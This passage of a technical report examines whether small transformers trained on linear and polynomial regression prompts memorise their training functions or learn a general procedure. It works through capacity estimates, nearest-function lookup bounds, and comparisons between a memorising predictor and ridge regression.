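# Testing whether small transformers memorise or generalise when they learn functions in context

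## The experimental setting and three meanings of memorisation

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained model to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Language models are the best-known case. If a prompt pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then gives "chien", a large language model will usually continue with "dog". It is hard to tell whether the model learned to translate from these examples, because its training text contained plenty of French vocabulary and the examples may have only singled out translation from among many tasks it could already do.

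Researchers who want a cleaner case train small transformers (the kind of neural network behind language models) from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each task is then a mathematical function, every right answer is computable, and the experimenter knows exactly what the training data contains. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) established this approach, and its models predicted the values of new functions very accurately. Researchers still disagree about whether such a model has stored its training data in some form or has learned a procedure that works on new functions.

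Take the function class of all lines, f(x) = ax + b. A function class is a family of functions with a common form, and the coefficients, here a and b, are the numbers that pick out one member. Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. A prompt might then read

0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, ?

where each input comes just before its function value. The coefficients themselves appear nowhere in the prompt. After one example, infinitely many lines are still possible, since infinitely many pass through the point (0.2, 0.3). The second example fixes the line. Its slope is (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5, its intercept is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the missing value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6. The same arithmetic works for any two examples with different inputs, provided they are clean, meaning that the values carry no noise. A polynomial of degree n takes n + 1 examples instead of two, and a linear function of d inputs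 with no intercept generally takes d. So there is a definite point after which the prompt contains everything needed, and any remaining error belongs to the model.

### The training recipe

Garg and colleagues mostly worked with linear functions of 20 inputs, f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w holds the 20 coefficients. Two distributions define the training data. The function distribution supplies the coefficients and the input distribution supplies the x values; in this case both are standard normal distributions in 20 dimensions. To build a prompt, the program draws one function, draws a series of inputs, computes the function's value at each, and strings the pairs together. The model then has to predict every value in the sequence from the pairs before it, and training minimises

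average over i of (M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁))²

where M stands for the model's output. The transformer is "decoder-only", so each position has access to earlier positions and to none of the later ones. One pass over a prompt therefore yields a prediction after no examples, after one, after two and so on.

The standard model has 12 layers, 8 attention heads (the components that combine information from different positions) and a width of 256, for a total of 9.5 million parameters. It uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, but is not trained on text. Training runs for 500,000 steps. Each step uses 64 new prompts, each with a new function and new inputs, for a total of 32 million prompts. A run with 20-dimensional inputs took about seven hours on a single graphics card.

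To speed up training, Garg and colleagues began with an easier version of the task, in which five of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero and each prompt had 11 pairs. They added one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps until they reached 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. In 20 dimensions, this curriculum made little difference to the final accuracy.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, restricted the problem to linear functions of one variable, as in the worked prompt. They kept the batch size and the number of steps but trained more than 30 models with 1 to 18 layers, and varied the training distribution among normal, uniform over an interval, and two-peaked. Within each training run, they used the same distribution for coefficients and inputs. Much of the later evidence comes from changing the distribution of one at test time while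 keeping the other fixed.

### Measuring the error

The basic measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Two simple baselines provide a comparison. The zero predictor always outputs 0, so its squared error on the worked prompt is 0.6² = 0.36. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, chooses the coefficients that minimise the total squared error on the examples in the prompt. On clean data it recovers the function exactly once there are enough examples. When the values are noisy, an exact fit would also fit the noise, and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, usually does better.

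An MSE is hard to interpret without the scale of the function values. When Naim and colleagues drew test coefficients from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the zero predictor had an MSE of 2.19. With a standard deviation of 10, it had an MSE of 199.31. An MSE of 2 is therefore only slightly better than predicting zero in the first case, but about one per cent of the zero predictor's error in the second. Normalised MSE accounts for scale by dividing the MSE by the average squared true value, so the zero predictor always scores 1. Garg and colleagues report the same quantity, since they divide by 20, the average squared value of w·x in their setting. The "error rate" in the study of lines divides by the gap between the errors of the zero predictor and least squares, so it equals normalised MSE on clean data, where least squares makes no error.

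Naim and colleagues leave the first two predictions in each prompt out of the score, because identifying a line takes at least two points. Their test sets contain 100 functions, each with 64 sequences of 41 points.

### Two standards of success

A model can "learn a function class" in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, which Naim and colleagues call ICL₁, the model's error is close to zero when test functions and test inputs come from the same distributions as in training. In the strong sense, ICL₂, the model must work out a and b from the data points in the prompt, as least squares does. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) later formalised both senses in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, and their definitions can be paraphrased as follows.

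- In-distribution ICL (ICL₁): for functions and inputs drawn from the training distributions, and with enough examples to fix the function, the prediction falls within a small tolerance of the true value.
- Distribution-independent ICL (ICL₂): the prediction falls within that tolerance for every function in the class, every query in the function's domain and every set of examples that fixes the function.

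The model that Garg and colleagues trained does well by the weak standard. Its normalised error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, while least squares had zero error in both cases. These figures are averages over random prompts, so the model could still have large errors on a few of them. ICL₂ is far more demanding, because a model fails it by getting a single line wrong.

A model can fail ICL₂ without having memorised anything. For example, a model that fits every line with coefficients between −1 and 1 perfectly, but gets all others wrong, would fail ICL₂ by a wide margin, yet it need not have stored any individual line. Success at ICL₁ does not rule out memorisation either. Most of the interesting possibilities lie between the two standards, and distinguishing them requires specifying what the model might have memorised.

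### What a model could have memorised

In the crudest form of memorisation, verbatim storage, the model stores whole training prompts and answers by finding the one that matches. A correct answer is poor evidence of this. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. The paper therefore counts as "unintended memorization" only the information a model holds about a particular dataset beyond what it holds about the process that generated the data. It measures this by compression. A model has memorised an item to the extent that the item can be described more briefly with access to the model than with knowledge of the process alone. In the worked prompt, the value 0.6 follows from the line, so producing it is not evidence of memorisation. The inputs 0.2, 0.6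 and 0.8 were drawn at random, so if access to the model shortened their description, the model would hold information about that particular prompt.

In function lookup, a subtler kind of memorisation, the model stores the training functions and uses the prompt only to pick the one that fits best. Suppose it has stored only two lines, 0.5x + 0.3 and −0.7x + 0.1. Given the worked prompt, it picks 0.5x + 0.3, which misses both examples by 0.1, and outputs 0.7 where the true value is 0.6. More examples from the same line would not help, because the model has not stored that line. When the prompt comes from a training function, more examples help the model identify it, so the error falls as the prompt grows, just as it would for a model that was fitting a line. Lookup's error on new functions depends on how densely the stored functions cover the class.

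Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made this idea precise with a memorising predictor, the best possible predictor under the assumption that the function is one of the finite set used in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) applies the distinction between memorising and generalising to linear functions, classification and drawing balls from urns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends on the one before, and the memorising predictors infer which training chain produced the prompt. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses the terms "task retrieval" and "task learning" for much the same distinction.

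A model may also show range dependence, meaning that it depends on the range or frequency of its training values without storing any particular prompt or function. Multiplying both coefficients in the worked prompt by ten gives the sequence 0.2, 3, 0.6, 5, 0.8, with 6 as the right answer. For least squares, only the scale has changed. But if all training coefficients and inputs lay between −1 and 1, no function value in training could exceed 2, and a model that is accurate on the original prompt may make a large error on the scaled one. Naim and colleagues found this kind of dependence in all their models, whose predictions level off at what the researchers call boundary values.

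Whether range dependence counts as memorisation depends partly on the definition. The process that generated the data never produces values above 2, so a model that encodes this limit has generalised under the definitions of Morris and colleagues. Naim and colleagues, in the study of lines, describe the boundary values as memorised. Both usages are defensible, but evidence against memorisation in one sense may not be evidence against it in the other.

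### Why the usual check for overfitting says little

In ordinary machine learning one looks for memorisation by comparing the error on the training set with the error on a separate test set. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, write the classical decomposition as

test error = training error + (test error − training error)

where the bracketed term is the generalisation gap. A large gap suggests that the model has fitted peculiarities of its training samples. This presupposes that training goes over the same samples repeatedly. Nakkiran and colleagues contrast that "Real World", for instance 50,000 images used 100 times each, with an "Ideal World" in which every step brings fresh samples, for instance five million images used once.

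The standard recipe for in-context learning trains the model in the Ideal World, where each batch is new when the model makes its predictions on it. The training loss at that moment therefore estimates the test error on the training distribution, and there is no gap between the two to look for. Garg and colleagues remark that "overfitting to the training data is not an issue" and switch off dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting.

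Low error on fresh prompts is evidence against exact recall of old ones. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds of memorisation, because the fresh prompts come from the same functions or ranges as the old ones. Raventós and colleagues, for example, draw new inputs and noise for every training sequence but take the functions from a fixed list. A model that only looked up functions in that list would still have very low error on the usual test, which uses new sequences from the listed functions. Detecting the lookup requires testing the model on functions outside the list.

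In their study of lines, the boundary values suggested to Naim and colleagues that the models had memorised at least part of their training, so they tested whether the models had simply overfit. They concluded that the models had not, because the training data were too large for the parameters to store, noise in the input did not improve error rates, and models with different training distributions performed similarly on tests near the training range. The models also performed better than pure memorisation would allow on functions with coefficients absent from training. Naim and colleagues conjectured that the model draws on stored sequences close to the prompt and adjusts them to fit, but they had not shown that transformers work this way.

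The four reasons do not all apply to the same hypothesis. For example, the size of the data is an argument against verbatim storage but hardly one against range dependence, since storing the two ends of an interval takes almost no space. For each kind of memorisation, the table shows the expected result of each test if that kind alone explained a model's low error, with least squares for comparison.

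| Test | Verbatim storage | Function lookup | Range dependence | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the training set with the model's capacity | Low error requires room for the prompts | Low error requires room for the coefficients; error on a new function is at least that of the best stored match | No limit from capacity | No limit from capacity |
| Limit the number of training functions | High error on fresh prompts, even from training functions | Low error on training functions, higher error on new ones; the gap shrinks as the list grows | Similar error on training functions and new ones from a well-covered range | Same error on training functions and new ones |
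| Add noise to the training data or the prompt | Noise in stored values reappears in the predictions | Noise in the prompt does little harm while the right stored function still fits best | Noise does most harm where it pushes values out of the training range | Error rises with noise in the prompt and falls with more examples |
| Sweep the training and test distributions | High error on fresh prompts at every test width | Error grows with distance from the nearest training function; a shift in inputs alone matters little | Low error inside the training range and high error outside; the limits move with the training distribution | No error on clean data at any width |
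| Hold out coefficients | High error on held-out coefficients | Error grows with the size of the gap around the held-out values | Low error in a small gap inside the range, high error beyond its ends | No error on clean data |

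## Comparing the size of the training set with what the model can store

The simplest argument against memorisation is that the training data would not fit into the model. Naim and colleagues use it in their study of lines, writing that each parameter "would have to encode on average sequences for over 100 different functions". That figure is wrong, but their conclusion about storing whole training sequences still holds once it is corrected. The argument's strength against function lookup depends heavily on how many coefficients a function has.

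### Counting functions and parameters

Under the standard recipe the model meets 32 million functions, one for each training prompt. At 41 points per prompt, this makes about 1.3 billion points, the total that Naim and colleagues also give. (The shorter prompts at the start of the curriculum lower it by about 2 per cent.)

The model that Garg and colleagues trained has 9.5 million parameters, so that comes to about 3.4 functions, or 138 points, per parameter. "Over 100" per parameter is therefore right for points but about thirty times too high for functions.

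The study of lines also gives 32 million parameters for its largest models. The training set would then contain one function and 41 points per parameter, so "over 100" does not follow from that count either. The count also looks too high. In a GPT-2-style model, a layer of width d has roughly 12d² parameters, or 0.79 million at a width of 256. Twelve such layers have 9.4 million parameters, and eighteen, the most in the study, have 14.2 million. The later paper by Naim and colleagues uses 12 layers and builds on the code of Garg and colleagues, so its main model has just under 10 million parameters.

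The training set and the model's capacity have to be compared in bits, so even the corrected ratio of lines to parameters is of little use for judging whether the model can store the lines. A parameter is a 32-bit number, and a line can be described with two rather imprecise numbers, so it isn't obvious that 3.4 lines per parameter is too many.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of transformers by training them on data that contains no pattern. Each training sequence had 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text), and a random generator picked every token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token then carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits and one sequence 704 bits. Since no rule connects the tokens, a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about that particular sequence. For a model trained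 on N sequences, their compression measure of memorisation then becomes

memorised bits = 704N − (code length of the N sequences, given the model)

As N grew, this quantity rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. The plateau was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision. The configuration closest to that of Garg and colleagues had 8 layers, a width of 256 and 6.86 million parameters, and it stored about 27 million bits in 32-bit precision. At these rates, a model with 9.5 million parameters would store around 35 million bits, or roughly one bit for each function in its training set.

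Other measurements give lower rates. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits per parameter of factual knowledge such as the capital of a country. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer transformers with a single attention head, trained to memorise random labels, and measured 0.785 bits per parameter. The table applies each rate to 9.5 million parameters and 32 million functions. Its last row assumes that all 32 bits of every parameter store data.

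| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total for 9.5 million parameters | Bits per training function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | 3.83 | 36 million | 1.1 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | 3.51 | 33 million | 1.0 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 19 million | 0.6 |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 7.5 million | 0.2 |
| Physical ceiling | 32 | 304 million | 9.5 |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), for instance, defines it as the largest set of facts that a model memorises completely, so recalling 99 per cent of a set does not count as memorising it. A lookup table for functions has no such threshold, because a coefficient stored to two decimal places is still useful.

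None of these experiments used models that read and output real numbers, so the rates carry over only as orders of magnitude. Morris and colleagues describe their own figure as a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. But their training was far more favourable to memorisation than the standard recipe for in-context learning, which shows the model each prompt once. They trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so the model saw even a dataset of eight million sequences about 256 times. By the end of training on that dataset, it had memorised only about 55 per cent of the plateau amount, and the researchers expected the figure to keep rising with more passes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which the capacity for facts also depends on the number of passes.

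These uncertainties hardly matter for verbatim storage. A prompt from a clean line is determined by 41 random inputs and two coefficients. At a modest 10 bits per number, it takes 430 bits, so a model with 35 million bits could store about 80,000 of its 32 million training prompts. In 20 dimensions, a prompt has 41 × 20 inputs and 20 coefficients, and the model could store about 4,000. Even at the physical ceiling, the model has only 9.5 bits per prompt, less than one bit for each input.

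Storing a fraction of the prompts would not help much, because a new prompt almost never resembles an old one. Garg and colleagues point out that the inputs of 40 examples in 20 dimensions form an 800-dimensional space, where the chance of having seen a similar prompt is "astronomically low". For lines the space has only 40 dimensions, but covering every combination of just two positions along each axis would still take 2⁴⁰ prompts, or about a trillion.

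Matching is easier near the start of a prompt. Two examples from a line and a new input are five numbers, or 50 bits, and the model could store about 700,000 such fragments. That is enough to cover every combination of about 15 values for each number. Rounding the new input to the nearest of 15 values between −1 and 1 would alone cause a mean squared error of about 0.0005, while the transformer of Naim and colleagues averages 0.000009 over prompts with 2 to 40 examples. So verbatim storage doesn't explain the model's accuracy on short prompts either.

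### How well the best training function would do

Function lookup needs far less space, since the model can discard the inputs and store only the coefficients. In 20 dimensions, 32 million weight vectors at 10 bits per coefficient still take 6.4 billion bits, but a model might need only some of the vectors. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how accurate the model would be if it had stored every weight vector from its training and could always pick the best one for the prompt.

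Let w be the true weight vector and v a stored one. For a query x whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the average of (v·x − w·x)² is the squared distance between v and w. After normalising by the number of dimensions, the lookup error is

(smallest value of ‖v − w‖² among the stored vectors v) / 20

averaged over new vectors w. To estimate it, Garg and colleagues drew a set of stored vectors and 500 test vectors from the training distribution, found the nearest stored vector for each test vector, and averaged the results. They did this 20 times with new draws. With 32 million stored vectors the mean was 0.216, and with 10,000 it was 0.505, compared with the transformer's 0.0006 after 40 examples.

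This test favours the lookup hypothesis by ignoring the limits of the model's memory and assuming that the model always identifies the best stored vector, however little information the prompt contains. Even so, lookup's error of 0.216 is over 300 times the actual model's. An error of that size means that the best of 32 million vectors typically misses each coefficient by about 0.46, when the coefficients have a standard deviation of 1.

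A larger table would barely help. By Shannon's rate–distortion theory, which gives the smallest average error achievable with a given number of stored items, N vectors in d dimensions cannot bring the normalised error for standard normal coefficients below

N^(−2/d)

even if someone chooses the vectors as cleverly as possible. In 20 dimensions, a tenfold increase in N multiplies this bound by 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79, so it removes only about a fifth of the error. Getting down to 0.001 would take at least 10³⁰ vectors. The bound for 32 million vectors is 0.18, so the random vectors of the training set, at 0.216, are already not far from the best possible table of that size.

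Garg and colleagues also trained models on restricted data. In one series, they drew every training function from a fixed list of weight vectors, with new inputs each time. The model learned something non-trivial from 1,000 vectors, and with 10,000 its error on new functions was close to that of the model trained on 32 million. In the other series, they fixed the prompts, inputs included, and turned off the curriculum because its simplified prompts would have added to the number of distinct prompts. Results became non-trivial at 100,000 prompts and, at one million, approached those of the model trained on unrestricted data.

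The run with 10,000 vectors is more informative about lookup, because the size argument does not apply to it. The list contains 200,000 coefficients, which take 2 million bits at 10 bits each, about 6 per cent of the estimated capacity. Each vector also came up about 3,200 times in training. The model therefore had enough room and repetition to memorise the list, yet it predicted new functions far better than the 0.505 that the list allows. This is direct evidence of something other than lookup, at least with this many functions; the behaviour changes when the list is much shorter.

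The comparison assumes that the model answers with one stored function. If it could combine several, with weights chosen to fit the prompt, the lower limit would no longer apply, because every vector in 20 dimensions is a weighted sum of any 20 linearly independent ones. But finding the right weights is a regression problem, so I think calling such a model a lookup table would be misleading.

Naim and colleagues conjecture that the model adjusts stored sequences that lie close to the prompt. This mechanism falls somewhere between lookup and regression, and the nearest-vector test does not rule it out.

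### The same test for lines

A line has two coefficients instead of 20, which makes the result very different. Neither group of researchers ran the nearest-function test on lines, so the calculation below is new to this report. It uses the setting of the later paper by Naim and colleagues, where a, b and x are uniform between −1 and 1 and the 12-layer transformer has an MSE of 9 × 10⁻⁶.

If the model answers with a stored line whose slope is off by s and whose intercept is off by t, its prediction at input x is off by sx + t. The average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 1/3, so the line's mean squared error is s²/3 + t².

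Now let the model store N random lines. In the plane of slopes and intercepts they are N points scattered over a square of side 2, with a density of N/4. The chance that none of them lies within a distance r of the true line is about exp(−πr²N/4), so the squared distance to the nearest one averages 4/(πN). Slope and intercept contribute equally, which makes s² and t² both 2/(πN) on average, and

MSE ≈ (2/(πN)) × (1/3 + 1) = 8/(3πN) ≈ 0.85/N

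With all 32 million training lines in store, the MSE would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, some 340 times lower than the transformer's. About 94,000 random lines would be enough to match the transformer. (If the model picks the line with the lowest prediction error instead of the nearest coefficients, the constant falls from 0.85 to 0.74. Lines near the edge of the square have fewer neighbours, which raises the error very slightly.)

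Evenly spaced lines do better than random ones. On a square grid with spacing h, each coefficient is off by at most h/2, and its squared error averages h²/12. The MSE is therefore

(h²/12) × (1/3 + 1) = h²/9

which equals 9 × 10⁻⁶ when h = 0.009. Such a grid has about 222 values along each axis, or roughly 50,000 lines. The training set contains a line very close to every point of this grid, so a suitable selection of 50,000 training lines would work about as well.

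Eight bits can distinguish 222 values, so each line takes 16 bits and the whole table takes 0.8 million bits, a little over 2 per cent of the model's estimated capacity of 35 million. The table would fit even at the much lower rate that Song and Ye measured. A real model would also have plenty of room for the parameters needed to compare the prompt with the stored lines, and for the somewhat larger table needed because two examples with nearly equal inputs do not reliably identify the best line.

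Training on each line only once is only a weak reason to think a model could not build such a table. The 32 million training lines fall into 50,000 grid cells, so each cell receives about 640 nearly identical lines. In 20 dimensions, even the closest of 32 million vectors is a poor match for a given vector, so the model never trains on a similar function twice.

In the study of lines, Naim and colleagues report errors to one decimal place for models trained on normally distributed coefficients. Every such model with at least two layers scores 0.0 at the training scale, which means only that its MSE is below 0.05. A model could achieve that by storing about a hundred well-chosen lines, with ten values for the slope and ten for the intercept.

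Quadratics need a larger table than lines. The transformer that Naim and colleagues trained on quadratics has an MSE of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. By the nearest-function calculation in three dimensions, a table would need roughly 800,000 random quadratics to match that accuracy. At 8 bits per coefficient, it would take about 19 million bits, over half of the estimated capacity. The table might still fit, but adding one coefficient removes most of the margin that made the argument so weak for lines.

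### Whether a model with room for a table would use it

The size argument therefore rules out verbatim storage in both settings, and the nearest-function test rules out lookup in 20 dimensions. Neither rules out lookup for lines, but that isn't evidence that models of lines use a lookup table.

Naim and colleagues tested the model trained on lines at intervals of 20,000 steps and found that its error levelled off and then fluctuated within a narrow range, although every step brought new functions. A table that kept growing with the training set would halve its error each time the number of lines doubled, so the model is not simply accumulating lines. The plateau is equally consistent with a table of fixed size and with an imprecise fitting procedure. If the model does use a table, the table is inefficient, since 35 million bits would hold a grid of about 1.7 million lines, with an MSE around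 3 × 10⁻⁷, some thirty times lower than the transformer's.

Experiments on Markov chains give a direct count of memorised tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the share of training chains that the model memorises starts to fall once there are more than about 256, and a linear extrapolation suggests that the model would memorise none at about 5,000. This count does not transfer directly to lines, because a line needs only two numbers rather than a whole matrix of transition probabilities, and many lines are near-duplicates of one another. Memorising a table of 50,000 lines may therefore be less ambitious than the comparison suggests.

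The most useful evidence comes from a different task, division modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around after reaching the prime. Song and Ye trained small transformers on this task and held back half of all the problems for testing. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits if treated as random. At the measured 0.785 bits per parameter, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. If models memorised whenever they had enough capacity, those above this size should learn the training answers first and solve the test problems later, if at all.

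Instead, many models with more than enough capacity solved both halves at the same time. The delay appeared consistently only in considerably larger models. Song and Ye explain this by the relative speed of memorising and generalising. They measured how long each model took to memorise an equally large set of random answers, and how long it took to learn division well enough to solve the test problems. Smaller models learned the rule sooner than they could have memorised the answers. Larger models memorise faster, and the size at which memorising becomes faster than generalising correlated with the size at which the delay began to appear, though with a systematic offset.

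Memorisation time in these experiments depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. It was about

12 × e^(11.1f)

passes through the data, so roughly 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and 3,100 at half. Morris and colleagues had found a simpler pattern on ordinary text, where models began to generalise only once the data exceeded their capacity. The results on division show that this order is not universal.

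If the same kind of race takes place when a transformer learns lines, the outcome depends on whether gradient descent finds a procedure for fitting lines before it builds a good enough table. We can't infer this from the number of parameters. The 640 near-duplicates per grid cell suggest that there is enough repetition for a table to form. But the run with 10,000 weight vectors shows that, in 20 dimensions, a transformer can learn to handle new functions even when it could store all its training functions.

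## Limiting the number of training functions

The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 weight vectors also performed well on new ones. A model trained on a much shorter list becomes very accurate on the listed functions but poor on others. Experimenters can therefore use the length of the list to test for memorisation. They train the model on prompts from K fixed functions, then compare its error on fresh prompts from those functions with its error on functions outside the list. A model that looks up functions will have a higher error on those outside the list.

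Models trained on a short list of functions are also useful as controls. A transformer trained on 32 functions memorises in a known way, so any other proposed test for lookup should detect it. A test that gives the same result for this model as for one trained on millions of functions isn't detecting lookup.

### The memorising predictor and ridge regression

Suppose a prompt contains examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ + noise, where the noise is normal with variance s². The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an average over all candidate functions, in which each candidate v counts in proportion to its probability given the examples. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the prior probability of v times

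exp(−R(v) / 2s²), where R(v) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − v·xᵢ)²

R(v) is the sum of the squared residuals, which are the amounts by which v misses the examples. The memorising predictor and ridge regression both follow from this expression and differ only in the prior.

The memorising predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE, gives each of the K training vectors v₁, …, v_K a prior probability of 1/K and all other vectors a probability of zero. The factor 1/K cancels, and the estimate of the weight vector is

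ŵ = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(−R(vⱼ) / 2s²) / Σₗ exp(−R(vₗ) / 2s²)

Before the first example, the estimate is the mean of the list. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to the vector with the smallest residuals, and the predictor becomes a function lookup. This happens sooner when there is less noise.

Ridge regression follows from a normal prior, with mean 0 and variance τ² for each coefficient. The probability of v is then proportional to

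exp(−R(v) / 2s² − ‖v‖² / 2τ²)

This is again a normal distribution, so its mean lies at its peak, where R(v) + (s²/τ²)‖v‖² is smallest. Setting the gradient to zero gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + (s²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs, y contains the values and I is the identity matrix. The ridge penalty is s²/τ², so noisier data pull the estimate more strongly towards zero.

The memorising predictor has the lowest possible average error on the K training functions, while ridge regression has the lowest possible average error on new functions from the normal distribution.

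### An example with two stored functions

In a simple case, the functions have a single coefficient, f(x) = wx, and the training list contains only w = 1 and w = −1. With s² = 0.25 and τ² = 1, the ridge penalty is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, every example has the input x = 1, and the noise happens to be zero.

Suppose the prompt comes from a new function, w = 0.5, and contains the single example (1, 0.5). The stored function w = 1 misses the example by 0.5, so its weight is proportional to exp(−0.25/0.5) = e^(−0.5). The stored function w = −1 misses it by 1.5, so its weight is proportional to exp(−2.25/0.5) = e^(−4.5). The odds are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, which makes the weights 0.982 and 0.018. The memorising predictor therefore estimates w as 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, while ridge regression gives 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

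| True w | Number of examples | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stored) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.800 |
| 1 (stored) | 16 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 (new) | 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

On the stored function, the memorising predictor is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression needs many. On the new function, more examples make the memorising predictor worse, because they increase the weight on w = 1. Its squared error at x = 1 rises from 0.215 to 0.25 and stays there, while ridge regression's error falls from 0.01 to 0.00006.

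An unlucky choice of test function can hide the difference between memorising and generalising. If the new function is w = 0, the two stored functions fit equally well however long the prompt is, and the memorising predictor's estimate of 0 is right by accident. Averaging over many randomly drawn new functions is safer.

### The threshold in noisy regression

Raventós and colleagues introduced this comparison for transformers. They worked in 8 dimensions, with standard normal coefficients and inputs, a noise variance of 0.25 and prompts of up to 16 examples. Their main model had 8 layers and a width of 128. They trained it for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each, or 128 million in total.

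With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It was close to optimal on the training functions and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. Above 64 functions it began to outperform the memorising predictor on new functions, and by about 32,000 it matched ridge regression.

The error changes gradually between these points, so the researchers located a threshold by giving the model more data while keeping K fixed. They doubled and quadrupled the batch size and measured the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each reference predictor. More data moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor when K was below 2¹⁴ (16,384) and towards ridge regression when K was above 2¹⁵ (32,768). Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

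The threshold therefore marks a change in the effect of further training. A model starts to handle new functions much earlier, which is why the run with 10,000 vectors could go well even though a list of that length may lie below the threshold.

Above the threshold, the transformer approaches ridge regression, which is surprising because memorising would give a lower training loss. All training prompts come from the K listed functions, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on those. The transformer also has plenty of opportunity to learn each function, since even with 2¹⁵ functions each one appears in about 3,900 prompts. Ridge regression gives the predictions of a Bayesian with a normal prior over all weight vectors, although the training data contain only K of them. Raventós and colleagues call the transformer's behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian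 optimum for the training set.

At this list length, the two predictors are still easy to tell apart. A table of 2¹⁴ vectors in 8 dimensions has a normalised error of at least 0.09 on new functions, by the rate–distortion bound, whereas ridge regression's error falls to about 0.03 by the end of a prompt.

The researchers tested whether the transformer stores the list of training functions, but too imprecisely to separate neighbouring ones. They replaced each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new functions. From 2¹³ training functions onwards, the transformer outperformed this smoothed predictor. They also tested functions on the path between two training vectors, rescaled to keep the vector's length typical. With 32 training functions, the transformer failed in the middle of the path, as the memorising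 predictor did. With 2¹⁵, it did as well there as ridge regression.

Too little training could also keep a model from memorising. In a smaller model with 4 layers and a width of 64, the threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions, and it stayed there when the researchers used eight times as much data. This is good evidence that the threshold is not simply due to too little training, though no finite run can show what would happen with unlimited training.

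Capacity seems to matter but can't be the whole explanation. The main model has 1.6 million parameters and the small one 0.2 million, by the rule of 12d² parameters per layer. If each coefficient takes 10 bits and the models have the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, the list at the threshold would take up between a fifth and a half of either model, so it would fit in both cases. The threshold is eight times higher in the model with eight times as many parameters, which suggests that it depends on the share of capacity that the list would fill. But widening the main model further did not change its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold and made the model less accurate.

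The threshold grew only moderately with dimension. Raventós and colleagues used a larger model, scaled the noise in proportion to the signal, and found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ functions in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2,000 functions per dimension.

### A threshold that theory can predict

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the threshold exactly for a much simpler model. Linear attention keeps the products between inputs that attention relies on but drops the normalisation step (softmax) and the other layers. Apart from one small extra term, its prediction for a query x is

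ŷ = xᵀΓb, with b = (d/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where d is the dimension, n is the number of examples and Γ is a matrix that the model learns in training. The inputs have variance 1/d, so b approaches the true weight vector w as the prompt grows. If Γ is the identity matrix, the prediction is then right for every w.

If there are fewer training functions than dimensions, however, training gives the model no reason to learn the whole identity matrix. K vectors span at most K directions, and the model can do well in training by passing those through and suppressing everything else, which in training is only noise. On a new function it then misses the part of w that lies in the other d − K directions. In the limit of long prompts and many of them, the error on new functions exceeds the error on training functions by

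(1 − K/d) × (1 + c·s²/(1 + s²)) when K < d, and by 0 when K > d

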